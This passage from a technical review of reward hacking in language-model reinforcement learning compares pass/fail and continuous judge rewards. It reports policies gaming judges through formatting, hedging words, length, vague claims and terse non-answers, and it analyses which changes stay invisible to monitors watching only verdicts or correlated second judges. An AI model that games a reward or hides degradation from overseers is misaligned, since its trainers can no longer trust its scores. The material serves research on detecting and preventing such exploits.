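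Lyu and colleagues tested this idea with 14 known kinds of exploit, seven judges and a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On its own, the policy produced these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, even a judge that accepted everything would take more than 10,000 steps to reward 300 of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples that included each exploit at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates between three versions of the policy, so that every exploit was rare in one version and common in another.

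They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. An exploit counted as established once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive regular tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first exploit to become established was the one with the highest exposure at the start. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted this exploit in six of those runs, and the policy's initial habits alone predicted it in two.

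The timing also fitted the theory. Doubling an exploit's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it took hold, and each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then. Exposure also accounts for the difference between the two verifiers that Huang and colleagues compared. On hard problems, the same starting policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs. The original verifier accepted the same tricks less often and was exploited in only one of three runs.

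Because the 36 runs involved so many planted exploits, Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which one exploit had the higher exposure but was either less common or less often accepted than the other. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take over. Blocking an exploit with a rule delayed exploitation only slightly. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken over, a different one took over 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

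When exploits were planted, they took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. Passes are rarer on hard problems, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on them as on easy ones.

The comparison with other responses matters too. In a large group where a share q of responses pass, an exploit that the judge accepts with probability a has the average advantage

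$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

If a = 60% and q = 20%, as on a hard problem, this quantity is +1.0. If q = 65%, as on an easy problem, it is about −0.1, so training would make the same exploit rarer. Lyu and colleagues weighted this quantity by how often the policy wrote each exploit. The weighted version was slightly better than exposure at separating the exploits that spread from those that did not.

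A more reliable exploit can overtake the first one to spread, just as the hack overtook the faithful approach in Geodesic's model. In several runs, a second exploit with a higher acceptance rate replaced the first. Exposure at the start of training does not predict these later changes.

The experiment shows that exposure can predict the order in which known exploits appear, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because Lyu and colleagues planted the exploits. In the main runs, planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. No exploits appeared in the three control runs without planted examples. All runs used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with whole-number answers, and a larger policy might develop exploits outside the 14 kinds. The method would also be difficult to apply to Su's case, because someone would first have to suspect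 that formatting was an exploit.

### When false positives do little harm

Some systematic errors persist without spreading. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of small Python exercises with about three tests each. With so few tests, wrong programs often pass, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the exercises, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with about a hundred stricter tests per exercise.

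The lenient tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new exercises, which Zhang always graded with the strict tests, the two sets of models differed by only 0.20 points. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap under 1.5 points would count as harmless, and the upper confidence limit on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only slightly, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end, and it did not grow when training ran twice as long.

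Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the strict tests and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the rest failed because the strict tests were faulty or the programs timed out. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong code.

The policy still did not learn to write more wrong programs that pass the tests. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and training mostly did not change how often they occurred. In the exercise with the most false positives, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. A likely reason training did not increase these errors is that they had no common feature to learn. A wrong program that passes three tests in one exercise is useless in the next, whereas headings and bullet points can make a judge more likely to pass an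 answer to any question.

Errors tied to particular questions can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct reference answers in maths problems with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhang's result also covers only small models and at most 800 steps. In a less certain, exploratory analysis, the policies trained on lenient tests improved about 1.6 points less on new exercises whose own tests were lenient. This did not clearly recur in two other model families.

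## Does a cutoff remove bias that a continuous score would reward?

A policy can exploit a biased pass/fail judge, but it might exploit the same judge's raw score more easily. The case for a cutoff is strongest when responses fall into a few classes, such as right and wrong answers, and all responses within a class are equally good. Any score difference within a class is then bias or noise, and a policy trained on the raw score can learn from it. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, if the bias is small enough, a well-placed cutoff removes these differences and keeps every useful one.

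### A cutoff midway between two classes

The proof uses two measures of a judge. Discriminative ability is the probability that the judge gives a better response a higher score than a worse one. Specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good responses the same score, so it equals 100% minus the oversensitivity. Two scores rarely match exactly, so both measures include a tolerance ε:

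$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Here r is the judge's score and u is the true quality, a whole number that all responses in a class share.

A judge can have high discriminative ability and low specificity. On the Wimbledon question, the reward model that scored Djokovic far above Farah had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%, with a tolerance of 3 points. Benchmarks for reward models mostly test discriminative ability, so a reward model can rank first on them and still be highly oversensitive.

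Now write the score as

$$r = d + s\,u + \eta$$

where s is the gap between neighbouring classes, d is a constant and η is the response's bias. Suppose there are two classes, bad responses with u = 0 and good ones with u = 1, and that the bias is always smaller than s/2 in either direction. Every bad response then scores less than d + s/2, and every good one scores more. A cutoff at d + s/2 passes all the good responses and none of the bad ones, so discriminative ability and specificity are both 100%. Bullet points can still move a score within its class, but they never change the verdict.

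The raw score also ranks every good response above every bad one. But with no tolerance, its specificity is zero, because two responses almost never have exactly the same bias. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. If the biases are uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2, the average of the two measures peaks at 83%, with a tolerance of two-thirds of the gap.

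### A bias of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6

Suppose that, without bias, bad responses score 0 and good responses score 1, and the cutoff is 0.5. A bias of 0.4 gives a bad response a raw score of 0.4, so it fails and the bias earns no reward. With a bias of 0.6, the same response passes and earns the full reward of 1, although its raw score is only 0.6.

The next table shows the advantages GRPO would compute for a group of eight with one good response, one bad response that has the bias, and six bad responses without it.

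| Response | Bias 0.4, raw score | Bias 0.4, pass/fail | Bias 0.6, raw score | Bias 0.6, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +2.44 | +2.65 | +2.22 | +1.73 |
| Bad, with the bias | +0.67 | −0.38 | +1.11 | +1.73 |
| Bad, without the bias | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.55 | −0.58 |

When the bias is 0.4, the raw score reinforces the exploit, but the cutoff penalises it. When the bias is 0.6, the cutoff raises the exploit's advantage by more than half compared with the raw score and reduces the good response's advantage by about a fifth.

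The cutoff helps most when the group contains no good response. GRPO magnifies small differences in raw score, so a bias of 0.01 toward one of eight otherwise equal bad responses would give that response the same advantage as a lone pass. With the cutoff, all eight responses fail and the biased one gets no advantage.

A cutoff also limits the reward from very large biases. A bad response with a bias of 3 has a raw score of 3, so training on raw scores would favour it over an honest good response, which scores 1. Under the pass/fail reward, the two are equal. In this example, the cutoff gives a bad response less reward than the raw score does when the bias is below 0.5 or above 1, and more when it is in between. But once an exploit passes, making the response good as well adds nothing to the pass/fail reward, whereas it would still add a full point to the raw score.

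Real biases rarely have a sharp upper limit, so Viswanathan and colleagues repeat the analysis with normally distributed biases. If the gap between good and bad responses is twice the standard deviation of the bias, about 16% of bad responses pass a midway cutoff and about 16% of good ones fail. Compared with the raw score at zero tolerance, the cutoff lowers discriminative ability from 92% to 71% and raises specificity from 0% to 73%. They prove that the average of the two measures is higher with the cutoff for every amount of bias and every tolerance smaller than the gap. But this average is a poor measure of exploitation, since a policy can learn to write more of the bad responses that pass.

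### What happens when the policy searches for larger biases

The guarantee requires a limit on the bias of every response the policy might write. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the bias as random across responses sampled from a reference distribution, but note that it is actually a learnable function of the response. Training changes the distribution of responses, so biases that were too rare to matter at the start can become common.

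A policy can also combine small biases. Suppose headings, a confident tone and an invented background section each add 0.2 to a bad response's score. Each is well within the limit, but together they add 0.6. Training on the raw score reinforces each feature separately, so the policy can learn them one at a time. Under the pass/fail reward, a bad response passes only if it has all three. If each feature appears independently in 10% of responses, all three appear together in one response in a thousand. The policy has to write that combination by chance before training can reinforce it, so the cutoff would delay the exploit but not prevent it.

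Even this delay requires a clear gap between good and bad responses. Explanations of vaccines vary by degrees, and some always fall just below the cutoff, where a small bonus is enough to change the verdict. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, write a score from 1 to 10 as a sum of pass/fail rewards:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[r \ge k]$$

A raw score works like a set of cutoffs, one at every level, so a one-point bonus always crosses exactly one of them and raises the reward. A pass/fail reward keeps only one of those ten cutoffs, so the same bonus raises the reward only when it crosses that one.

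The assumption can fail even before training starts. In the Wimbledon example, a wrong answer scored higher than the correct answer, Robert Farah, so no cutoff can separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Training on discretised reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues used a method called reward clustering in their training experiments, rather than one fixed cutoff. The method scores every response four times, each time randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses to the same prompt whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount, and gives the clusters rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of their average score.

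If there are two clusters, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from a pass/fail reward with a cutoff between them. If there is only one, the advantages are all zero. Often there are more than two, so the reward has several levels. The boundaries depend on each prompt's scores, whereas a developer's cutoff of 7 stays the same for every prompt. This makes clustering more flexible, but it can reward the best responses in a bad group even if none would meet a fixed standard.

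The researchers compared clustering with a median split, which passes the top half of the responses to each prompt. They used questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark that can have several correct answers, and counted scores within 10% of the spread as ties. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity.

| Reward model | Raw score | Median split | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% / 42% | 68% / 60% | 97% / 53% |
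| Skywork V2 | 98% / 45% | 67% / 60% | 96% / 50% |
| GRM | 97% / 41% | 67% / 59% | 83% / 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% / 35% | 66% / 59% | 85% / 56% |

The median split separates right answers from wrong ones poorly because it passes half of the answers however many are right. If two of eight answers are right and the reward model ranks them at the top, two wrong answers pass with them. Only eight of the 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (67%) then get different verdicts. A misplaced cutoff alone can make a pass/fail reward lose a third of the useful distinctions.

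To test the effect on training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known bias towards hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the models' training comparisons paired a response that followed an instruction with one that did not. In the other 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the hedged one counted as better.

Policies trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% spurious comparisons, they declined more and also hedged heavily. One answered a riddle with a casino, "possibly a nightclub", and after more training it inserted "possibly" throughout its answers. A policy trained on clustered rewards gave a plain answer to the same riddle and kept giving it as training continued. Clustering preserved performance on the main task in both settings and kept the extra hedging modest, though it did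 not eliminate it. These results are averages over three runs.

A second experiment used four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts. It compared raw and clustered rewards for each reward model at two KL penalty strengths and on three benchmarks, giving 24 comparisons, each based on three runs. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons and never worse by that margin.

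That criterion can miss a failure. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average score on competition mathematics fell from 51.6 with raw rewards to 33.4 with clustered ones. The drop did not count as significant because one of the three runs had collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3. The 24 comparisons also come from only eight training setups, since the researchers tested every policy on all three benchmarks. Still, ten clear gains and no clear losses would be unlikely if clustering did nothing. All of these runs started from the same model and used GRPO.

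### The same judge with and without a cutoff

The most direct test is to keep the same judge and change only whether its output is continuous or pass/fail. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo-N1* while training a chatbot for emotional conversations. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on pairs of more and less empathetic responses. The fine-tuned model identified the preferred response in 98% of test pairs, but the preferred responses in its training data tended to be longer, and it had learned to favour length.

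When the raw score was the reward, the policy began to write longer and longer responses, and the reward rose sharply after about 3,000 training samples. The researchers then used WorldPM's estimate of the probability that a response was better than a fixed reference answer as the reward, but the same problem appeared after about 4,000 samples. A binary reward for whether the response was better than the reference delayed the reward hacking compared with the probability.

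The example of combined biases predicts a delay. A slightly longer response raises the probability a little, but usually not enough to change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation: people also judge which of two answers is better rather than assigning exact probabilities, so the binary reward matches the human task more closely. In either case, WorldPM's preference for length remained, and the policy could still find it.

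The same project also produced a pass/fail judge that policies exploited severely. This judge decided whether a line of dialogue came from a person or a machine, without seeing the rest of the conversation. It was about 91% accurate on test data, but policies trained against it produced natural-sounding lines that made little sense in context. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by showing the judge the conversation, and kept the binary reward.

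### When the coarser reward measures something else

Binary rewards have also beaten continuous ones in comparisons where the two rewards measured different things. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately with their binary reward for factual accuracy and with VeriScore, a continuous reward that splits a response into claims and gives the share that retrieved documents support. In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a language model judges the overall quality of open-ended answers.

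| Measure | Before training | Trained on VeriScore | Trained on the binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard score | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Both rewards made the model more accurate, but only VeriScore clearly lowered the quality of its answers. The model trained on VeriScore learned to make vague, trivially true statements and to add irrelevant facts.

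The cutoff does not explain all of this difference. VeriScore looks for claims that the documents support, while the binary judge checks the whole response for contradictions. The binary reward also gives a 1 to "I don't know". The trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, which explains much of the fall in wrong short answers. Chen and colleagues stopped a run if its score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so they did not test how well either reward works under prolonged training.

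Two further experiments help separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of the judge. In one, Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5. The reward was still sensitive to style, and the quality of the policy's answers still declined. In the other, they kept the judge that looks for contradictions but had it rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The policy then exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. The pass/fail format therefore helped with the contradiction judge but did not fix VeriScore.

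An all-or-nothing reward that passes only error-free responses can also create a bias towards shorter ones. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a response with ten claims passes 35% of the time and one with three claims passes 73% of the time. An empty response always passes. A reward based on the share of correct claims would not favour the three-claim response over the ten-claim one, because the expected share is 90% for both.

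Chen and colleagues observed this exploit in one policy trained with a KL penalty of 0.001, which earned the binary reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B model also wrote less after training, but its biographies remained informative. Their average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

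In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) compared a binary reward with a denser one that gave partial credit for good form. Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads text and images, on 2,268 physics problems. The binary reward was 1 if a rule-based checker accepted the final answer and 0 otherwise. The denser reward added as much as 0.45 for putting the answer in a box, using recognised units and writing well-formed fractions. It also subtracted 0.25 for violating a conservation law, and was capped at 1.

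After 60 training steps, the binary reward led on three of four benchmarks with open-ended questions:

| Benchmark | Binary reward | Denser reward |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The comparison uses one random seed. Across three seeds, the binary reward's results on PhysReason had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so luck could explain part of the largest gap. On PhysOlym-A the standard deviation was only 1.7 points, which makes the 6.4-point gap there more convincing.

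Yang's explanation is that the extra terms mostly changed the ranking of wrong answers. The denser reward ranked 14.3% of pairs of responses to the same problem differently from the binary reward, and 87% of those pairs consisted of two wrong answers. In a worked example with four right and four wrong answers, a badly wrong answer with units and fractions received an advantage of −0.55, while one with no final answer received −1.69. The binary reward gave both −1, but the gap under the denser reward trained the policy to present wrong answers well.

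The binary reward in this experiment was not biased towards form, because the checker looked only at the final answer. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of leaving bonuses for form out of the reward, but does not test whether a cutoff can remove them. A cutoff of 0.5 on the denser scale would have reproduced the binary reward exactly, as the proof by Viswanathan and colleagues implies, because wrong answers scored at most 0.45 and right ones at least 0.75. Yang's code limited the bias in this case, but a learned judge's bias has no such guaranteed limit.

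### What a capped reward rules out

A pass/fail reward also has a maximum, which prevents a kind of failure that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses in reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. Suppose such a model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to one response in a million and a million points to one in a trillion. A policy can gain about 10 points on average by writing the 1,000-point response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is then about 0.08 nats. It can also gain 10 points by writing the million-point response once in 100,000 attempts, and the divergence is then only 0.00015 nats.

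With even rarer and larger errors, the divergence could be as small as one likes. The policy would earn a huge average reward, but almost all its responses would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. No KL penalty, however strong, protects against such errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to better responses. The open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

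With a pass/fail reward, writing one response an extra 1% of the time can raise the expected reward by at most 0.01. More generally, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gain in pass rate to

$$\Delta p \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A divergence of 0.00015 nats therefore cannot raise the pass rate by as much as one percentage point. A much larger gain in reward requires changing a substantial share of the policy's responses.

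This protection comes from having a maximum score, which does not require a cutoff. A scale from 0 to 10 also prevents extreme scores. GRPO limits their effect too, because no response in a group of eight can have an advantage above √7, whatever its raw score. The pass/fail format therefore adds this protection mainly when the raw score has no limit and the training algorithm does not standardise it.

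Common exploits do not depend on extreme scores. In the earlier example, where 3% of the starting model's responses were exploits that passed, a policy that wrote only those exploits had a KL divergence of about 3.5 nats from the starting model. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0035, while the expected reward rises from 0.05 to 1.

In their hedging experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues also tried clipping the most extreme 20% of the raw scores. This worked well when 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging, but when 20% did, the policy's performance on the main task collapsed.

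## What does a pass/fail reward hide from people monitoring the training?

A verdict doesn't show whether a response passed on merit or because of judge bias, although that bias still affects training. If a raw score changes without crossing the cutoff, the verdict stays the same, so the change earns no reward and a developer who monitors only the verdicts can't see it. Cole works out which changes stay hidden and how much a finer grade would reveal.

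### Stretching the scores around the cutoff

In Cole's model, each verdict compares an unreported score S with a cutoff c. A stretch moves every score away from the cutoff, or towards it, in proportion to its distance:

$$S' = c + d\,(S - c)$$

The scores spread out if d is above 1 and move closer together if d is between 0 and 1. Either way, no score crosses the cutoff. The table shows two such changes to the scores of five vaccine explanations, with the cutoff at 7.

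| Original score | Score with d = 0.5 | Score with d = 1.5 | Verdict in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Fail |
| 5.5 | 6.25 | 4.75 | Fail |
| 6.5 | 6.75 | 6.25 | Fail |
| 7.5 | 7.25 | 7.75 | Pass |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | Pass |

The pass rate is 40% in every column, but when d is 0.5, the worst explanation gains 1.5 points and the best one loses 1 point. A developer who wants excellent explanations would care about that loss but could not detect it from the verdicts.

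A stretch leaves every reward unchanged, so training neither favours nor penalises it, and it is not an exploit in itself. It could still happen as a side effect when updates that raise the pass rate also change how the policy writes.

### What a third grade adds

Suppose again that the raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, so that the pass rate is Φ((m − 7)/s). Stretching the scores about 7 by a factor of d multiplies both m − 7 and s by d, which leaves the pass rate unchanged, so nobody can work out the mean and the spread from the pass rate alone.

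Education researchers face the same problem when a state publishes only the share of students who reached a "proficient" score. That share gives one point of the score distribution, as Reardon, Shear and colleagues (2016) explain in *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments*. A statistician can recover both the mean and the spread if the state reports the share of students in each of at least three score categories, the cutoffs between them are known, and the scores are normally distributed.

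Suppose the vaccine judge also reports which failing explanations scored above 5. The table shows three policies with the same pass rate.

| Mean | Spread | Below 5 | Between 5 and 7 | Above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |
| 6 | 1 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 34% | 16% |

The middle grade separates them. Let z₇ and z₅ be the values of (m − 7)/s and (m − 5)/s, which the developer can read off the normal distribution from the shares above 7 and above 5. Subtracting one from the other removes m:

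$$s = \frac{2}{z_5 - z_7}, \qquad m = 7 + s\,z_7$$

For the policy in the middle row, z₇ is −1 and z₅ is +1, which gives a spread of 1 and a mean of 6.

Cole proves a general version for a judge that grades several criteria at once, such as soundness and presentation. Let μ be the list of mean scores, Σ their covariance matrix and τ the list of cutoffs. If the scores are jointly normal, two distributions produce the same pass/fail data exactly when

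$$\mu' - \tau = D\,(\mu - \tau), \qquad \Sigma' = D\,\Sigma\,D$$

where D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Each criterion can therefore have its own stretch factor. Stretches leave the correlations between criteria unchanged, so it doesn't help to look at which criteria tend to pass together. Once a criterion has a third grade and both of its cutoffs stay fixed, its factor must be 1. A fourth grade removes no further stretch, and any criterion that remains pass/fail keeps its own ambiguity.

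This result depends on scores being normally distributed and on some responses falling in the extra grade. Without normality, every passing explanation's score could fall from 9 to 7.5 while the failing ones stayed where they were, and the three grades would not change. Reardon and colleagues note that their method breaks down for a group whose members all fall in the top category. Once a policy passes almost every time, a grade below the cutoff provides little information, and the developer would need one above it.

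### The evidence from MATH and SciBench

Cole tested the result on a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. A 27-billion-parameter judge gave each response a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria. The prompts came from MATH-500 and from SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. About 17% of the grades were 0.5, which a pass/fail version would treat the same as 0.

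Cole fitted a normal model to 8,192 early responses from each of two problem sets, then stretched each of the seven criteria in turn by a factor of 1.5, for a total of 14 stretches. None changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts, but all 14 changed the distribution of three-level grades. The pass/fail result follows from the theorem, so it only confirms the calculation. The change in the three-level grades shows that this judge used its middle grade often enough for the stretches to be visible.

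The changes were small, but with 1,024 responses, the number sampled in one training step, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected the change in each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test was given the exact distributions and a real monitor would have to estimate them. The calculation also treats the responses as independent, although a training step contains 16 responses to each prompt.

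To tell ordinary improvement from other changes, Cole assumed that when a policy really improves, one shared factor, something like general competence, moves all the criteria together. On MATH and SciBench, this assumption predicted later grades better than assuming no change, though not precisely. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that the judge graded on four criteria, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical answers may improve on one criterion at a time. A monitor built on this assumption could not recognise ordinary improvement on HealthBench. The failure doesn't affect the theorem about stretches, which needs no shared factor.

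The judge's cutoffs also seemed to drift during training on MATH and SciBench, by more than sampling error would explain. A change in the middle grade could therefore come from a shift in the cutoffs rather than from stretched scores.

The experiments also don't show that hidden changes arise by themselves, because Cole constructed the 14 stretches. In ten further runs, the reward was designed to favour presentation and penalise soundness, and all ten left traces in the grades that ordinary improvement could not explain. Cole then searched the sampled responses in four ways for a harmful change that would leave no such trace, and found none. One search found a change that raised the reward by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.4, but Cole had set the threshold for harm at a five-point loss, and the change was not hidden well enough either. The training reward in the ordinary runs was also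 an average over seven criteria, so the evidence concerns what verdicts can reveal and doesn't show how policies change when they train on a single pass/fail verdict.

### A bias that looks like improvement

Some biases would stay hidden even if the judge gave continuous scores. For example, a confident tone might raise the score on every criterion, and raise it most on the criteria that respond most to real competence. The scores would then have exactly the distribution that a better policy would produce, even before rounding.

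Cole constructed an example from the MATH model with two versions. The shared factor rises in one and falls in the other, where a bias of this kind compensates for the difference. Seven criteria with three grades each allow 2,187 combinations, and each combination has the same probability in both versions. Yet the fitted relation between the shared factor and correct answers implies that the two versions' accuracy differs by 18.25 percentage points. No trained policy showed this gap. A bias that only roughly matched the pattern would be easier to detect. When Cole moved the example slightly away from the exact match, the idealised test detected the difference 94% of the time.

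Real judges let their impression of one criterion affect their scores on others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay grading and got mixed results. On two sets of essays where the same calibration covered language models and people, no model showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. A halo makes Cole's pattern more plausible, but it doesn't necessarily raise each criterion's score by the required amount.

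Bias is harder to detect when a judge gives only one overall score. There are no other criteria to compare that score with, so a one-point bias shifts it as much as a real one-point improvement would, and any uniform bias looks like progress.

### Training on the verdict and logging the score

Cole recommends asking the judge whether each criterion is fully, partly or not met, and rewarding these answers with 1, 0.5 and 0. Rewarding the middle grade would give up some of the protection that Viswanathan and colleagues found in coarse rewards. But the theorem only requires someone to record the extra grade, so a developer can train the policy on the pass/fail verdict and log the raw score.

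Logging the score often requires no extra grading, because the judge has already produced it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly separated the reward from the log. The judge graded each response against a full list of criteria in one call, but at every step the reward left out a random subset of them. The full score therefore remained available for logging.

Even if a judge outputs only a verdict or a rating, the developer can record the probability it gives to each possible answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average of this distribution is often a better score than the most likely rating. The distribution was wider when the judge did not write out its reasoning first, so these probabilities may provide less information when the judge reasons at length.

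Developers who logged the score would see every stretch in the table of five explanations, and changes within a grade, such as passing explanations that slip from 9 to 7.5. But they could not tell from the score whether a higher one was deserved. In an experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge with the true answer in its prompt rated answers to school maths problems from 1 to 5, and the policy trained on that rating. Without any restraint on the policy, the rating rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, so a developer who watched only the rating would have thought the run was successful.

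### Checking a sample against reference answers

Reference answers can expose a bias that moves every score together, because they don't depend on the judge. A check against them revealed the formatting exploit in Su's experiment, and such checks need fairly few labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated these audits on a model that answered 80.5% of a large question set correctly. With 200 labelled answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. They grouped answers by the model's confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size, but a plain random sample would have had an error of only about 2.8 points.

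A random sample of 200 responses would easily reveal a gap of 18 points, but not a decline of two. It can also miss a rare exploit. If 0.3% of responses use one, the sample contains none of them 55% of the time. A check for correct answers also doesn't measure other changes, such as whether a correct explanation has become harder to follow.

It might seem cheaper to label one sample, measure the judge's error rates, and then correct every later pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula, which inverts the earlier relation between the pass rate q and the true success rate p:

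$$p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and a policy that learns to exploit the judge changes them. Suppose the judge initially passes 90% of good explanations and 30% of bad ones, and the pass rate rises from 42% to 72%. The formula then implies that good explanations have risen from 20% to 70% of the output. But the pass rate would also be 72% if good explanations had stayed at 20% and the judge now passed 67.5% of bad ones. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to label new responses from the current policy.

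Those new human labels already give a direct estimate of accuracy. Choi and colleagues compared estimating accuracy this way with using the labels to correct the judge, for 56 model-judge pairs. Even under ideal assumptions, correcting the judge needed fewer labels for only six pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images.

### Asking a second judge

Open-ended tasks such as the vaccine explanations have no reference answers, so developers often check the training with another judge. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing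 to 72%.

The divergence between the curves is more informative than the gap, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount shifts its curve but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed with the policy, so they also examined the disputed criteria and the policy's writing, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

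Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three judges from different companies to check a training judge that graded against a list of criteria. They looked at the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. In training on medical tasks, the share of these that all three other judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

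Even with the strong judge, training made the model's answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the list of criteria, but preferred the model from before training when they assessed the answers without it. A second judge that applies the same criteria can find grading mistakes, but it misses faults that the criteria leave out.

Judges can also share a bias. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with a known better answer. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. More judges help less than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

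$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

If a confident tone raises the second judge's score as much as the first's, the check won't detect the problem. Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than divergence. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

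## Do outputs pile up just above the cutoff?

A vaccine explanation that scores 7.1 earns the same reward as one that scores 10, so the reward gives a policy no reason to prefer one score to the other. Capping a continuous reward has the same effect on scores above the cap. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested such a cap on rewards that steer a model while it writes. The cap reduced reward hacking, but it gave clearly better outputs the same reward as acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with the uncapped reward.

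A pass/fail reward is the same for every passing score, so whether outputs pile up just above the cutoff depends on the starting model, how training can change its scores, and whether a higher score has any drawback.

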